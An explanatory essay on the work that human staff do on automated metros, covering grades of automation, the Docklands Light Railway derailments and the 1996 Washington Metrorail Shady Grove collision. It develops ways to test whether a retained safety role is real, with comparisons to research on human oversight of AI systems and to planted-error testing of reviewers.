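# Human staff on automated metros and the problem of nominal oversight

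## How automated metros divide work between machine and staff

An automated metro is an urban railway on which machines do some or all of the driving. On some lines, a computer accelerates and brakes each train while a driver sits in the cab. On others, the trains have no cab, and staff watch and direct them all from a control centre. Engineers rank these arrangements by Grade of Automation (GoA), a scale that runs from GoA0, where a person drives by sight, to GoA4, where a train can run with nobody aboard.

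The driver's role is oddest at GoA2, in the middle of the scale, where a computer does most of the driving. As the train nears a platform, the computer brakes and stops it at a fixed point. The doors open automatically on some lines and at the driver's command on others. The driver watches the platform edge while passengers get off and on, closes the doors, checks that they have caught nobody, and presses a button to start. The computer then accelerates the train, holds its speed and brakes for the next station. Between stations, the driver watches the track ahead and stops the train if something is on it. If the track stays clear, the driver touches the controls only at stations. Under one-person operation, the driver is the only crew member aboard and is solely responsible for the doors.

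This division of labour follows *Railway applications* (2014), the part of IEC 62290 in which the International Electrotechnical Commission defines the grades. At GoA2, the standard makes the driver responsible for observing the track and staff responsible for a safe departure.

### Protection, driving and supervision

Separate systems handle the machine's share of the work, and the most important is automatic train protection (ATP), which enforces speed limits and keeps trains apart whether a person or a computer is driving. ATP relies on a movement authority, which is permission for a train to run only as far as a given point. Trains report their own positions, or equipment beside the track detects them, and each train's authority ends short of the train in front. The ATP computer uses the remaining distance to calculate the highest speed at which the train could still stop in time, and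 it applies the emergency brake if the train goes faster.

A train moving at speed *v*, whose brakes take *t* seconds to take effect and then slow it at a rate *b*, needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*b* to stop. With a delay of two seconds and a braking rate of one metre per second squared (figures for illustration only), a train at 72 km/h needs 40 + 200 = 240 metres, and one at 36 km/h needs 70. The permitted speed therefore falls steadily as the train approaches the end of its authority. Designers use pessimistic values in this calculation. IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), the current edition of the standard, defines the underlying "safe braking model" as one that allows for worst-case conditions and failures in combination.

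ATP protects only against the hazards described in its data, which chiefly cover other trains, points and speed limits. A movement authority does not include a passenger who has fallen onto the rails or a coat caught in a closed door. Staff or other systems have to deal with these hazards, and much of the disagreement about staffing is over which should do so.

Automatic train operation (ATO) does the driver's work of accelerating the train, holding a speed and stopping at stations, within the limits set by automatic train protection (ATP). The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) gives the example that ordering the emergency brake when a train exceeds its limit is safety-related control, while ordering the train to speed up or slow down to hold a chosen speed is not. If ATO brakes too late, the train overruns its stopping point or ATP halts it, and passengers lose some time. Replacing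 a human driver with ATO therefore changes the risk of a collision between trains less than a passenger might suppose, because a good ATP system already backed up the human driver.

Central supervision sits above both. Control centre staff manage the line as a whole, with computers that set routes and adjust the timetable. They deal with delays and failed trains, and can close a stretch of track after an incident. On many newer lines they work with communications-based train control, in which trains and trackside equipment exchange data continuously. The *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* (2020), from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), found this system on 72% of the length of fully automated lines.

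When any of this equipment fails, the usual response is to stop the train. A train cannot steer around a danger, but unlike an aircraft in flight, it can stop safely. ATP also protects the stopped train from behind, because the next train's authority to move ends short of it. Designers can therefore make braking the default, so that a fault causes a delay instead of a potentially fatal accident. The brakes go on if the data link drops out or a train's duplicate computers give different answers.

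The rule has exceptions, because passengers on a burning train are usually better off at a station than in the tunnel between two. IEC's definitions allow for this. A "safe place" is somewhere passengers can leave the train at minimum risk, such as a station or a refuge on the line. After an incident the operator may declare a zone in which no train may run, but for certain identified hazards a train already inside may drive out. Once a train has stopped, somebody has to find out what went wrong, and then either move the train or get the passengers off it.

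### The five grades

For each grade of automation, IEC assigns twelve basic functions of train operation to staff or to the system. The table condenses these functions. IEC refers only to "operations staff", so the table follows UITP in distinguishing drivers from attendants, staff who ride among the passengers.

| Task | GoA0: on sight | GoA1: non-automated | GoA2: semi-automated | GoA3: driverless | GoA4: unattended |
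|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trains apart | Driver | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Keep to a safe speed | Driver | Driver, with some machine checks | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Accelerate and stop | Driver | Driver | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Watch the track and prevent collisions with people or obstacles | Driver | Driver | Driver | Machine | Machine |
| Work the doors and start safely | Driver | Driver | Driver | Attendant | Machine |
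| Detect and handle emergencies | Driver | Driver | Driver | Attendant | Machine, control centre staff, or both |

The entries for the machine are minimum requirements. An operator may also automate tasks that IEC assigns to staff, so drivers on two GoA2 lines can have rather different jobs.

At GoA2, the machine drives the train, but the driver keeps eight of the twelve functions on the IEC's full list. Six of those eight pass to the machine only at the last step, from GoA3 to GoA4: the doors, the gap between train and platform, the conditions for starting, putting trains into and out of service, monitoring their condition, and emergencies. The count shows that acceleration and braking are a small part of the job, but it doesn't measure how much work or risk each function carries, since a committee could have divided the list differently.

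The step from GoA2 to GoA3 removes the driver from the front cab. IEC notes that a line then needs additional measures, because nobody there can see a hazard and stop the train. In practice, these measures focus more on keeping people off the track than on detecting them there. The most common is platform doors, which are barriers at the platform edge that open only when a train is in place. They line up with the train's doors, which is one reason ATO has to stop trains so precisely. According to UITP, 77% of stations on fully automated lines had platform doors at the end of 2018, as did 87% of those built in the previous ten years. The main alternative is a detection system that halts trains when something enters the track. Platform doors also create a hazard, since a passenger can get stuck in the narrow space between them and the train.

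The published tables differ on GoA4, the highest grade of automation. UITP's simplified version marks operation during a disruption as "automatic". In IEC's more careful version, the system, control-centre staff, or both detect fire, smoke or a derailment and answer passengers' calls. People therefore still have a part in emergencies at this grade, but they are no longer on the train.

IEC published the third edition of the standard in April 2025, and the technical changes it lists do not affect the grades. They concern a diagram of the system's surroundings and the list of outside equipment it connects to, which now includes the train-washing machine. More relevant to staff, the new edition replaces the 2014 term "driver" with "train operator", defined as someone aboard who is in charge of driving the train or "able to drive it for degraded ...", meaning after something has failed. The definition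 therefore covers a person whose only job is to stand by.

A grade also doesn't measure safety. Both editions use phrases such as "safe station departure" but state that these are not based on a hazard analysis, and both leave the transport authority to decide on a risk analysis for its own line. IEC makes the GoA2 driver responsible for preventing collisions with people on the track, but whether a driver at 72 km/h can stop before hitting a person who falls from the platform depends on distance and time.

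### From the Victoria line to unattended networks

London opened the Victoria line in 1968 with trains that ran themselves between stations once an operator in the cab had closed the doors and pressed the start buttons. Kobe opened a line that needed no driver in 1981, and UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) dates metro automation from that year. Lille followed in 1983. Nuremberg converted an existing line to driverless operation in 2009, and Paris did the same with Line 1 in 2012.

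Few existing lines have been converted to full automation. UITP attributes this to the difficulty of installing the system on a line while it carries passengers. At the end of 2018, seven European cities, again including Paris, had confirmed further conversions, but these made up only about 7% of the growth UITP then expected. Community of Metros' *Research*, from a group of operators that pool their experience, gives Madrid's Line 6 as a more recent example. Most GoA4 lines were therefore designed from the start to run without a driver, and an older line may still have drivers largely because of its age.

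UITP counted 2,279 km of GoA4 line in 60 cities at the end of 2023, up from 205 km in 2000. These lines made up 11% of the length of the world's metros, up from 6% ten years earlier, but had only 9% of the world's metro cars. Rollingstock World reported a lower figure for 2023, 1,686 km and 9% of metro length, from a study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger. The reason for the gap is unclear. UITP's own count is safer to use because it comes with a published definition of a metro and a yearly series.

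Forecasts of the length of automated metro lines have been both too low and too high. When the world had 53 fully automated lines, UITP expected 2,200 km by 2025, as International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025* reported, and the industry reached that length two years early. UITP next forecast that the late-2018 total of 1,026 km would triple by 2023, but it a little more than doubled.

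Much of the recent growth is in China. The China Association of Metros' bulletin *2025 年中国内地城轨交通线路概况* (2026) lists 69 fully automated lines in 25 mainland cities at the end of 2025, totalling 1,976 km. This is 15% of the country's urban rail, including trams and light rail. A year earlier the total was 1,486 km, according to Hou, Feng and colleagues (2025) in *2024 年中国内地城市轨道交通运营线路概况*, so the network grew by a third in twelve months. China's total is now equal to 87% of UITP's world total for 2023. The present world total must be well above the "2,300 km" in *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro* (2026), a study by RATP Dev, an operator of automated lines, because the study lists only about 1,000 km for China.

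None of these figures shows how many trains run without staff. UITP counts a line as fully automated if it was designed to run with nobody aboard, but some operators still put an attendant on every train, an arrangement known as attended GoA4. Staff who no longer drive may therefore still be aboard, in a cab or among the passengers, on both partly and fully automated lines. Operators and unions commonly describe them as a safeguard. But to prevent harm, they must notice the hazard, know what to do, be allowed to do it, and have the equipment and time to do it. No grade of automation guarantees any of these conditions.

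## What makes a retained safety role real, and how to test it

A person aboard an automatic train can be useless against one hazard but valuable against another, sometimes within the same minute. At 05:22 on 4 April 2008, a train on London's Docklands Light Railway left Deptford Bridge station in the dark and hit a steel drilling jig that contractors had left across a rail overnight, derailing one axle. The railway has no drivers, but each train carries an attendant who works the doors, checks tickets and can drive manually if the automatic system fails. When the train began to jolt, the attendant turned his key in the door panel to apply the emergency brakes, and the train stopped on a viaduct seven metres up. He called the control centre and moved the passengers into the car nearer the station. By 06:03 they had all climbed down a ladder and walked back to the station. None of the 59 people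 aboard was injured.

The control centre wanted the attendant at the front of the first train of the day to watch for obstructions, but after a muddled radio exchange he stood at a door instead. The train would probably have hit the jig even if he had been at the front. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch repeated the journey at about the same time of morning for its report, *Derailment of a Docklands Light Railway train, near Deptford Bridge station* (2009). It found that an attendant at the front could see 15 to 20 metres ahead, while a train at 30 km/h needed 22.3 metres to stop in an emergency. The train that derailed was doing 37 km/h. An attendant at the front could still have braked sooner once the train left the rails.

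### Working, nominal and vestigial roles

A retained role is a *working role* when it lowers the expected harm from a named hazard. It is a *nominal role* when someone describes it as a safeguard against a named hazard but the person in it could rarely change the outcome. The look-out's role on the first train was nominal for the hazard of hitting an object in the dark, but working for the hazard of a derailed train that keeps going. We therefore can't say whether attendants are "safety staff" without naming the hazard. A ticket inspector who can't prevent fires does not have a nominal role unless someone claims that inspectors prevent them.

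*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a paper on AI, describes a similar problem as "fictional human oversight", meaning arrangements that keep the appearance of human control while weakening the control itself. That term covers a whole arrangement, whereas "nominal" applies to one hazard at a time and is therefore easier to check.

A *vestigial role* is one that continues after the task it was created for has ended. The Docklands look-out is an example. When the railway opened in 1987, the first train of the day ran empty to check that the line was clear, so an obstruction would endanger only the attendant. Around 1995, the railway began carrying passengers on this train, but the written procedure still described it as empty. A committee twice rejected a correction, the second time over its formatting. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that, by 2008, the operator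 had not properly worked out what the first train was for or which risks it controlled.

The look-out was still of some use. In December 2004, a train struck metal troughing that contractors had left beside the rail, and in January 2006 another struck concrete slabs that vandals had put on the track. Both times an attendant at the front pressed the emergency stop button, and neither train derailed. Calling a role "vestigial" therefore describes its history but doesn't settle whether it is worth keeping.

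### The five conditions as a chain

The five conditions for preventing harm, from noticing the hazard to having the time to act, must all hold on the same occasion, so their probabilities multiply:

P(all five) = P(notice) × P(know | notice) × P(allowed | notice, know) × P(equipment and time | notice, know, allowed)

The upright bar means "given", so the second factor is the chance that the person knows what to do if they have noticed the hazard. Equipment and time share a factor because better equipment reduces the time needed. A stop button within reach, for example, is quicker to use than one in a locked cabinet.

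With invented values of 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 for the four factors, the product is 0.16. Out of 100 hazards, the person notices 80 and knows what to do about 64 of those. They have permission to act on 32 of the 64, and the equipment and time to act on 16. They can therefore help with fewer than one hazard in six, even though no factor is below 0.5. Improving the lowest factors would help most. Perfect attention would raise the product from 0.16 to 0.20, while full permission would raise it to 0.32.

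Using plain averages instead of conditional probabilities can give the wrong answer. Suppose an attendant is allowed to stop the train only at stations, but can reach a stop control only between them. If the train spends half its time in each place, the attendant has permission half the time and a control within reach half the time. Multiplying these averages gives a 0.25 chance that the attendant can stop the train, but the true chance is zero because the attendant never has both at once.

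At Deptford Bridge, an attendant at the front would have had a stop button, permission to press it and instructions to do so. He might have seen the jig, though it was about the same colour as the rail and the concrete. The last factor was close to zero, so the product was too. Other metro accidents involved different failures. The operator lacked permission at Shady Grove, near Washington, in 1996, and the driver's attention failed at Finchley Road, London, in 2018. In Taichung, Taiwan, in 2023, the problems were equipment and time.

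The product is an upper limit. Someone who meets all five conditions may still freeze, or not bother.

### Comparison with research on AI oversight

That gap is clearest beside a similar list from research on AI. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what the person overseeing an AI system needs in order to do so. They name four conditions:

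- *Causal power*: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- *Self-control*: the person can decide on an action and carry it through.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to do the job properly.

On their account, someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions.

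The two lists overlap a good deal. Permission and equipment are both forms of causal power, which for Sterz and colleagues excludes "pseudo-options" such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. Noticing a hazard belongs partly under epistemic access and partly under self-control, because they say a person loses self-control when a job is so dull that a normal person's mind must wander. They treat time pressure as weakening the other conditions, because a few seconds may be too short to understand a warning or, in extreme cases, to press the button.

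On a railway, it makes sense to list time separately because an attendant with perfect knowledge and a working brake can still have seven metres too little to stop the train. Permission should also be separate, since rules and equipment fail for different reasons and different people have to fix them. However, the five conditions leave out intentions. An attendant who dislikes filling in forms may allow a doubtful departure, and Sterz and colleagues make a similar point about overseers who must file a report whenever they override a system.

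They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so a probability describes it better than a yes or no. The table shows the two lists side by side and adds a way to test each condition on a railway.

| Condition | Closest condition for AI oversight | Possible test on a railway |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the hazard | Epistemic access, self-control | Planted hazards in a simulator or on a closed line |
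| Know what to do | Epistemic access | Unannounced drills |
| Be allowed to do it | Causal power | The rule book, and how managers treated staff who stopped a train needlessly |
| Have the equipment | Causal power | Staff reach and operate the control during a drill |
| Have the time | None; time pressure weakens the others | Seconds or metres available, against those needed |
| None | Fitting intentions | Covert checks of routine duties |

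Time is the easiest of these to test, as the measurements at Deptford Bridge showed. After the accident, the operator told staff to run the first passenger trains at 30 km/h, but at that speed a train still needed more distance to stop than the attendant could see ahead. Scaling down from the measured stopping distance gives a maximum speed of between 20 and 25 km/h for stopping within 15 metres, before allowing for the attendant's reaction time.

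The nuclear industry formally requires this comparison. According to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of engineering standards, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* sets time requirements that an operator's action must meet before a safety analysis may count on it. The criteria also help to decide whether a machine must perform the action instead. For fires, the title of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) usefully separates whether a crew could perform an action from whether they would do so reliably.

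### Harm averted and harm caused

A role can be nominal against a famous hazard and still be worth keeping for duller ones. A simple formula adds them up:

Net value = sum over hazards of (*f* × *p* × *L*) − *C*

Here *f* is how many times a hazard arises in a year, *p* is the chance that the person prevents the harm, *L* is the harm they avert each time they succeed, and *C* is the harm they cause in a year. The formula is only meant for comparing cases and does not come from any railway standard or published study.

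Suppose, with invented numbers, that a train on a line would hit an obstacle once a year, injuring two people, and that attendants prevent one in a hundred of these collisions. They then avert 0.02 injuries a year. Suppose the line also has ten evacuations a year, and in each an attendant has a 40% chance of preventing one injury. That averts another four. If attendants' own mistakes injure one person a year, they avert 3.02 injuries on balance. An operator who justified the attendants by pointing to obstacles would be relying on only 0.02 of the 4.02 injuries they prevent.

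*L* should count only harm that nothing else would have prevented, which is hard to establish even after a careful investigation. The recorder on the Deptford Bridge train couldn't show whether the attendant's key or a fault caused by the impact had applied the brakes, though the Rail Accident Investigation Branch concluded from other evidence that the attendant had applied them. The Branch also considered what might have happened if he had been injured or at the rear, which on the longer trains then entering service would have been even further from the derailment. The motors could have driven the derailed train on until it struck something solid, such as a platform ramp. This assumed that the track kept its power, but a short circuit cut the power five seconds after the brakes came on. The attendant probably helped, though by less than the worst case suggests.

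*C* is not zero either. On 10 March 2009, repeated signalling failures disrupted the same railway, one of which stopped a train outside West India Quay station. Its attendant drove it on by hand, in a mode that capped the speed at 20 km/h but gave only limited automatic train protection. He missed an indicator whose lamp had failed, then didn't notice that the points beyond it were set the wrong way, and the train derailed at about 10 km/h. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Derailment of a Docklands Light Railway train near West India Quay station* (2010) also describes errors in the control centre, where the controller hadn't locked the points, had switched off a display of which track sections were occupied, and was busy with another train. All 80 passengers got off safely. With nobody aboard to drive it, the train would have waited on a viaduct for staff to reach it, so the sum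 should include the benefit of moving stranded trains as well as the risk of derailing one.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also judges human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It warns that overseers can add errors and biases, and that a poorly designed role can create an illusion of control. A full account of *C* would include that illusion, for instance where managers rely on a look-out and put off buying obstacle detection equipment. The formula leaves out wages, so a role with a positive net value may still be a worse use of money than platform doors.

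### Why a quiet record proves little

In October 2007, an attendant on the Docklands Light Railway pressed the button to close the doors while standing on the platform, and the train left without her (The Register, *Docklands train runs off without operator*, 2007). The train didn't need her to drive it, but there was no emergency on the journey, so the incident didn't test how useful she would have been in one.

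The same difficulty affects anyone whose job is to catch rare mistakes. Suppose a machine errs once in 1,000 cases and a reviewer catches 80% of its errors. The chance of a catch in any one case is 0.001 × 0.8, or 0.0008, so the chance of no catches in 2,000 cases is (1 − 0.0008)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 20%. A reviewer who catches only 5% of errors has about a 90% chance of catching none. A record with no catches is therefore some evidence of a poor reviewer, but a good reviewer would produce one a fifth of the time. A good reviewer would have to check nearly 5,800 cases before the chance of catching nothing fell to 1%.

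*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal for dividing software security work between people and AI, claims that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate "is not reviewing". That conclusion would be fair over tens of thousands of cases, but over a few hundred it is only a suspicion. The paper's table of indicators is more careful, since it compares the override rate with the machine's measured error rate and adds a test with planted faults.

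Many interventions don't prove that a reviewer is skilled. Someone who rejects good work at random will also intervene often, and Sterz and colleagues note that people in badly designed jobs may override a system just to feel needed. A reviewer's confidence is not a reliable guide either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of people checking the work of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. Participants missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

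### Planted errors

Because real errors are rare, the direct remedy is for an examiner to plant some among a reviewer's ordinary cases. With 20 planted errors, the reviewer who catches 80% should find about 16, and the one who catches 5% should find about one. A pass mark of ten would misjudge either reviewer less than once in a thousand tests. It would take 20,000 ordinary cases to produce that many real errors, and nobody would know how many the reviewer had missed.

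Airports have tested security screeners with planted threats for years. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button on seeing a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it was planted. The method measures performance and also counters people's known tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare.

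Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of results from one European airport, covering 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. About 3% of bags received one. To find how many images it takes to tell screeners apart, they measured reliability, the share of the spread in scores that comes from real differences between people. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 in the earlier years. That is enough to compare groups, but a score used to decide whether someone needs retraining should have a reliability of at least 0.8, and preferably 0.9. Twenty planted errors are therefore enough to distinguish a competent reviewer from a very poor one, but too few to distinguish a competent reviewer from a slightly better one.

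They then compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of them. The odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half for each standard deviation in a screener's score on planted images. This is the most important result because it connects the artificial test to something close to the real task. An earlier study had found such a link in one dataset but not in another.

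The programme has limits. Screeners did better on planted images than in covert tests, so a score of 90% doesn't mean they would find 90% of real weapons. Scores also rose over the four years until many screeners were near the top of the scale, and by the last half-year the scores needed 189 images to reach a reliability of 0.7. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from seeing the same pictures again. They also had no usable count of false alarms, because screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized bottles.

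Some planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them. They judged that 34% had a visual flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for those added to bags. At many European airports, screeners who score too low must retrain before they return to work, which gives them a reason to learn to spot fakes.

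The choice of errors matters as much as their realism. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, a difference that would be hard to see in everyday use. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had created by removing information instead of inserting a mistake. People can miss absences too, as the attendant at West India Quay did when he passed an unlit indicator. A railway that tested its staff only with things that appear, such as dummies on the track, would not learn whether they notice when something is missing.

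### Deterrence, and behaviour under test

Planted errors measure whether staff notice problems, but some staff may be useful without noticing any, because their uniformed presence deters theft or vandalism. Ariel, Bland and Sutherland (2017), in *‘Lowering the threshold of effective deterrence’*, tested this at railway stations in South West England. They randomly assigned stations to either extra patrols by unarmed security guards or the usual routine, and tracked the guards for six months. The stations assigned extra patrols received 41% more guard visits and had 16% fewer crimes reported by victims.

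This is good evidence that presence can matter. A count of interventions would have missed the effect, because deterrence prevents hazards from arising, which lowers *f* in the net-value formula. But deterrence works only on people who can choose to behave differently, so it does nothing about hazards such as a drilling jig or an electrical fire. The trial also studied guards on directed patrols at stations, whose work differs from that of attendants checking tickets on trains. An operator that claims its attendants deter hazards should test this as Ariel and colleagues did, by comparing similar places with more and fewer staff.

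People also act differently when they suspect a test. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose planting flaws in AI agents' work to test the people who review it, with airport screening and undisclosed samples in clinical laboratories as precedents. They know of no published test of this kind on those reviewers, and they warn that one would probably overstate real performance because reviewers might suspect it. The airport screeners knew the system was monitoring them, which may be one reason they scored higher on planted images than in covert tests.

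Reviewers who know they are being tested may be more alert than usual, which inflates their scores. Planting a small number of errors in ordinary work throughout the year reduces this problem, because reviewers can't tell which cases are tests. Their extra alertness then becomes part of the safeguard, though it may fade if the programme stops. Occasional covert tests can show how inflated the scores are. A low score is informative even if it is inflated, because a reviewer who finds only one in 20 planted errors while expecting them is unlikely to do better during ordinary work without planted errors.

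## Authority to intervene: Washington Metrorail since 1995

Tests with planted errors show whether staff notice a hazard, but not whether anyone will let them act on it. On the night of 6 January 1996, a driver on Washington's Metrorail noticed that the computer was running his train unusually fast and told the control centre twice. The controller who took the calls was also worried, but told him to keep the train in automatic mode. Within about three minutes of the first call, the train slid past the platform at Shady Grove, the last station on the Red Line, and hit an empty train parked beyond it. The driver died, and his two passengers, who were in the rear car, were unhurt.

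The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996) reconstructs the night of the collision from radio tapes, the control system's log and interviews. The Board found that the trouble had begun seven weeks earlier, when the rules on who could drive changed.

### How managers ended manual driving

Metrorail opened in 1976 with ATO driving the trains and a driver in each cab. In bad weather drivers switched to manual mode above ground, and the rules required them to enter stations at no more than 25 mph. In July 1988 managers made manual driving compulsory for a period each week to keep drivers familiar with it. From 1991 drivers also drove the first trip of each day manually, in case moisture had collected on the rails overnight or work crews had left tools there. ATP still enforced the speed limits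 in manual mode.

Over four wet days in November 1995, an unusual number of trains developed flat spots on their wheels, which happens when a locked wheel slides along the rail. One engineering branch blamed the drivers because the cars had been in manual mode at the time. The director of engineering thought the evidence was too weak and did not forward the branch's recommendation, but senior managers restricted manual driving anyway. On 17 November the control centre's superintendent issued a notice forbidding manual mode "except in an emergency situation". The notice cancelled the manual first trip, and a memorandum three days later cancelled the weekly practice.

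Nobody consulted the safety office. The notice went only to controllers, while drivers got a memorandum restating the old rule that they needed permission to switch to manual operation. Drivers therefore didn't know that controllers now had orders to refuse it.

The early results were poor. Trains overran stations 14 times in the first 17 days of November and 49 times in the remaining 13, although less than half as much rain and snow fell in the second period. Staff reported 82 flat wheels in the six weeks before the change and 92 in the six weeks after it. The National Transportation Safety Board acknowledged that other factors may have affected both counts, but it found no sign that managers had looked at them. It also criticised the managers for giving drivers no way to keep up their manual skills.

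### The night of the collision

Between Rockville and Shady Grove, ATP allowed 75 mph (121 km/h), but the control centre normally set a lower limit of 59 mph, mainly to save energy and reduce wear. Trackside equipment sent the lower limit to each train while it stood in a station. This limit was not part of ATP and was not fail-safe.

Soon after ten o'clock, as snow moved in, drivers began reporting that their trains were sliding past platforms. One of the two Red Line controllers said that he asked the superintendent several times to allow manual driving and that the superintendent refused each time. The superintendent didn't remember the requests, but told investigators he would have refused them because of his instructions.

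At 10:27 the driver reported that he had overrun Twinbrook station by the full length of his four-car train. At Rockville he overran by one car, and the other controller told him to open the doors of the remaining three. This was routine, but the front car was out of range of the equipment that sent the 59 mph limit. When the train pulled away, the computer defaulted to the highest speed that ATP allowed.

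At 10:35:30 the driver, then travelling at about 45 mph, reported that his display showed a target of 75 mph. The controller replied that the overrun had caused the reading and told him to continue in automatic. Seventy seconds later the driver reported that he had reached 75 mph, and the controller acknowledged this. At 10:37:05 the controller asked whether the speed had dropped. The driver read out 35, but this was the computer's target speed. The train was still travelling at more than 50 mph, about 1,140 feet from the platform.

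The controller later said he hadn't felt he was in an emergency where he could overrule the system and "put my job on the line". On earlier occasions he had asked whether to stop a train running at 75 mph and been told no, as had the superintendent. Yet a board in the control centre still listed 59 mph as the system-wide limit, and the deputy general manager for operations said after the accident that a train at 75 mph clearly had a problem and somebody should have slowed it.

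The ban on manual driving had an exception for emergencies, but nobody had defined what counted as an emergency. To use the exception, controllers had to decide for themselves to declare an emergency, and the managers who would later judge that decision had already told them to trust the system.

### Why the brakes could not stop the train

A train's braking distance is *v*²/2*b*, where *v* is its speed and *b* its braking rate. Investigators measured *b* for an identical train, spraying the rails with water and detergent to imitate the snow. Depending on the brake setting, the train slowed by 1.27 to 1.50 mph per second from 60 mph and by 1.11 to 1.26 mph per second from 75 mph. At 75 mph, full braking gave the lowest rate.

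The train began to brake 2,822 feet before its stopping mark at Shady Grove and 3,422 feet before the point of impact. The table compares these distances with those calculated from the formula, with speeds converted to feet per second.

| Speed | Braking rate | Distance to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 mph | 1.3 mph per second, slippery rail | About 1,960 ft | Stops with some 860 ft to spare |
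| 75 mph | 1.18 mph per second, slippery rail | About 3,500 ft | Passes the mark and reaches the parked train |
| 75 mph | 1.65 mph per second, assumed in the design of ATP | About 2,500 ft | Stops before the mark |

The second result is close. The braking rates measured at 75 mph give stopping distances of about 3,270 to 3,720 feet, so the test train might have stopped just short of the parked one. The accident train braked slightly worse than the test average, at an estimated 1.06 to 1.14 mph per second. With a rate of 1.1, the formula gives a speed of 37 mph at the stopping mark and 22 mph at the parked train. The investigators estimated 36 mph at the mark and 22 to 29 mph at the parked train.

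The last row shows why ATP didn't prevent the collision. Its designers had assumed that a train could always slow by at least 1.65 mph per second, but the specification for the equipment that stops wheels from sliding allowed as little as 0.88. The two had probably been incompatible for most of Metrorail's history. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, manual driving in bad weather had hidden the problem, because stopping then depended on the driver's judgement.

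Drivers had therefore been controlling a hazard that nobody had identified, so any estimate of the net value of their role would have left it out. This is a reason to withdraw a long-standing role gradually and watch what happens, which Metrorail's managers did not do.

The collision doesn't prove that only a driver could have dealt with slippery rails. The parked train should have been on the other track, but managers had given that instruction orally and staff often ignored it. A speed limit that defaulted to a low value when the system failed would also have prevented the collision. Engineers installed new braking software within three weeks. In two later tests in automatic mode on slippery rails, the train braked from 71 and 72 mph and stopped at or before the mark.

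### The driver's stop button

The driver didn't need the controller's permission to stop. Rule 3.1 made drivers ultimately responsible for their passengers' safety, whatever anyone told them. He had one button that made ATO stop the train and another that applied the emergency brakes. When he first reported the 75 mph target, he could have stopped in roughly 1,150 feet, and most of the 2.68 miles to Shady Grove still lay ahead. The head of driver training said she had taught him that trains must never exceed 59 mph, and that a driver who saw a higher target should stop and call the control centre.

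This is a serious objection to the view that the driver lacked permission to stop. The National Transportation Safety Board agreed that he had the authority, "if not the obligation", to stop if he thought the train was in danger, but it doubted that he thought so. He had been driving trains for a little over two months, had probably never gone faster than about 60 mph, and had almost certainly never driven in such weather. He reported the speed promptly, and the controller's calm replies may have reassured him. He also could not slow down only a little, because either button would have stopped the train, against a direct instruction.

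After the crash, investigators found the emergency button pressed in. They couldn't tell whether the operator or the impact had pressed it, but if the operator did, he was too late. The Board concluded that he had "acted in accordance with his limited experience".

A more experienced driver might well have stopped, so someone in the driver's role could have prevented the collision. But rule 3.1 gave permission to intervene only to a driver who recognised a danger, and this driver was relying on the control centre to tell him whether there was one. The controllers were better informed, because they knew that trains were overrunning stations all along the line and that another train was parked beyond Shady Grove, but they had less freedom to act on what they knew.

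In its finding of probable cause, the Board named the management and board of directors of the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which runs Metrorail. They had made the automatic system standard in all weathers without understanding its limits, had not let operating staff, especially controllers, use their own judgement on safety, and had not enforced the rule about parked trains. The finding did not mention the driver's failure to stop.

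WMATA changed the rules within a month. In bad weather, no train was to have a target speed above 49 mph. A driver who saw a higher one had to call the control centre, and had to stop if nobody answered at once. Controllers had to tell the driver of such a train to stop, then continue in manual mode. The same order repeated rule 3.1 and required drivers to stop if anyone of any rank gave them an unsafe instruction. These rules relied much less on judgement, because they tied the decision to stop to a number on the display.

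### Fort Totten, 2009

Metrorail's next fatal collision between trains happened just before five o'clock on 22 June 2009, near Fort Totten station on the Red Line, when a train in automatic mode hit the back of a stationary one at about 49 mph. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train, and 52 went to hospital. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traced the cause to ATP, which had stopped detecting the stationary train, so permission to intervene was not the problem in this case.

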